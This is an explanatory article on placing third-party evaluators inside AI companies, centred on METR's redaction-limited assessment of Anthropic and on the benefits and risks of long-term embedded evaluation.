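Evaluators inside a company could check reports that nobody outside can verify. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies as the first of three steps towards slowing down. He committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for others. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

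METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed example so far of what such access can produce. METR's staff began work on 12 August, a month before Amodei made the pledge, so the pledge did not prompt the assessment. Over 11 weeks they interviewed people and saw information that no outsider could have assembled from published data: measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute that went into each, benchmark results for internal models, and Anthropic's forecasts for future models.

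The terms were better than those of METR's earlier reviews in 2026, when Anthropic could have vetoed publication. This time Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. METR could also say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR had asked for similar terms after the earlier reviews.

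Anthropic used its right to redact so extensively that METR had trouble describing some of the redactions without revealing what they covered. METR responded with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see from such a table which evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

An embedded evaluator who stayed for a year could see whether a company's forecasts came true, learn of a new model while it was still in training, and repeat the same measurement every quarter. Rein found vulnerabilities in three weeks, but the company will keep changing its systems, so someone needs to keep checking them.

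A long stay also has drawbacks. An evaluator who works beside a company's staff may come to share their assumptions, and one who has read its most valuable research may find it hard to work for anyone else. Companies could limit both problems by letting the evaluator's employer rotate staff and by accepting evaluators from more than one organisation. The company and the employer should also agree in advance on what the evaluator may publish if the company ends the arrangement, because the public would then most need to hear from someone who had worked there.
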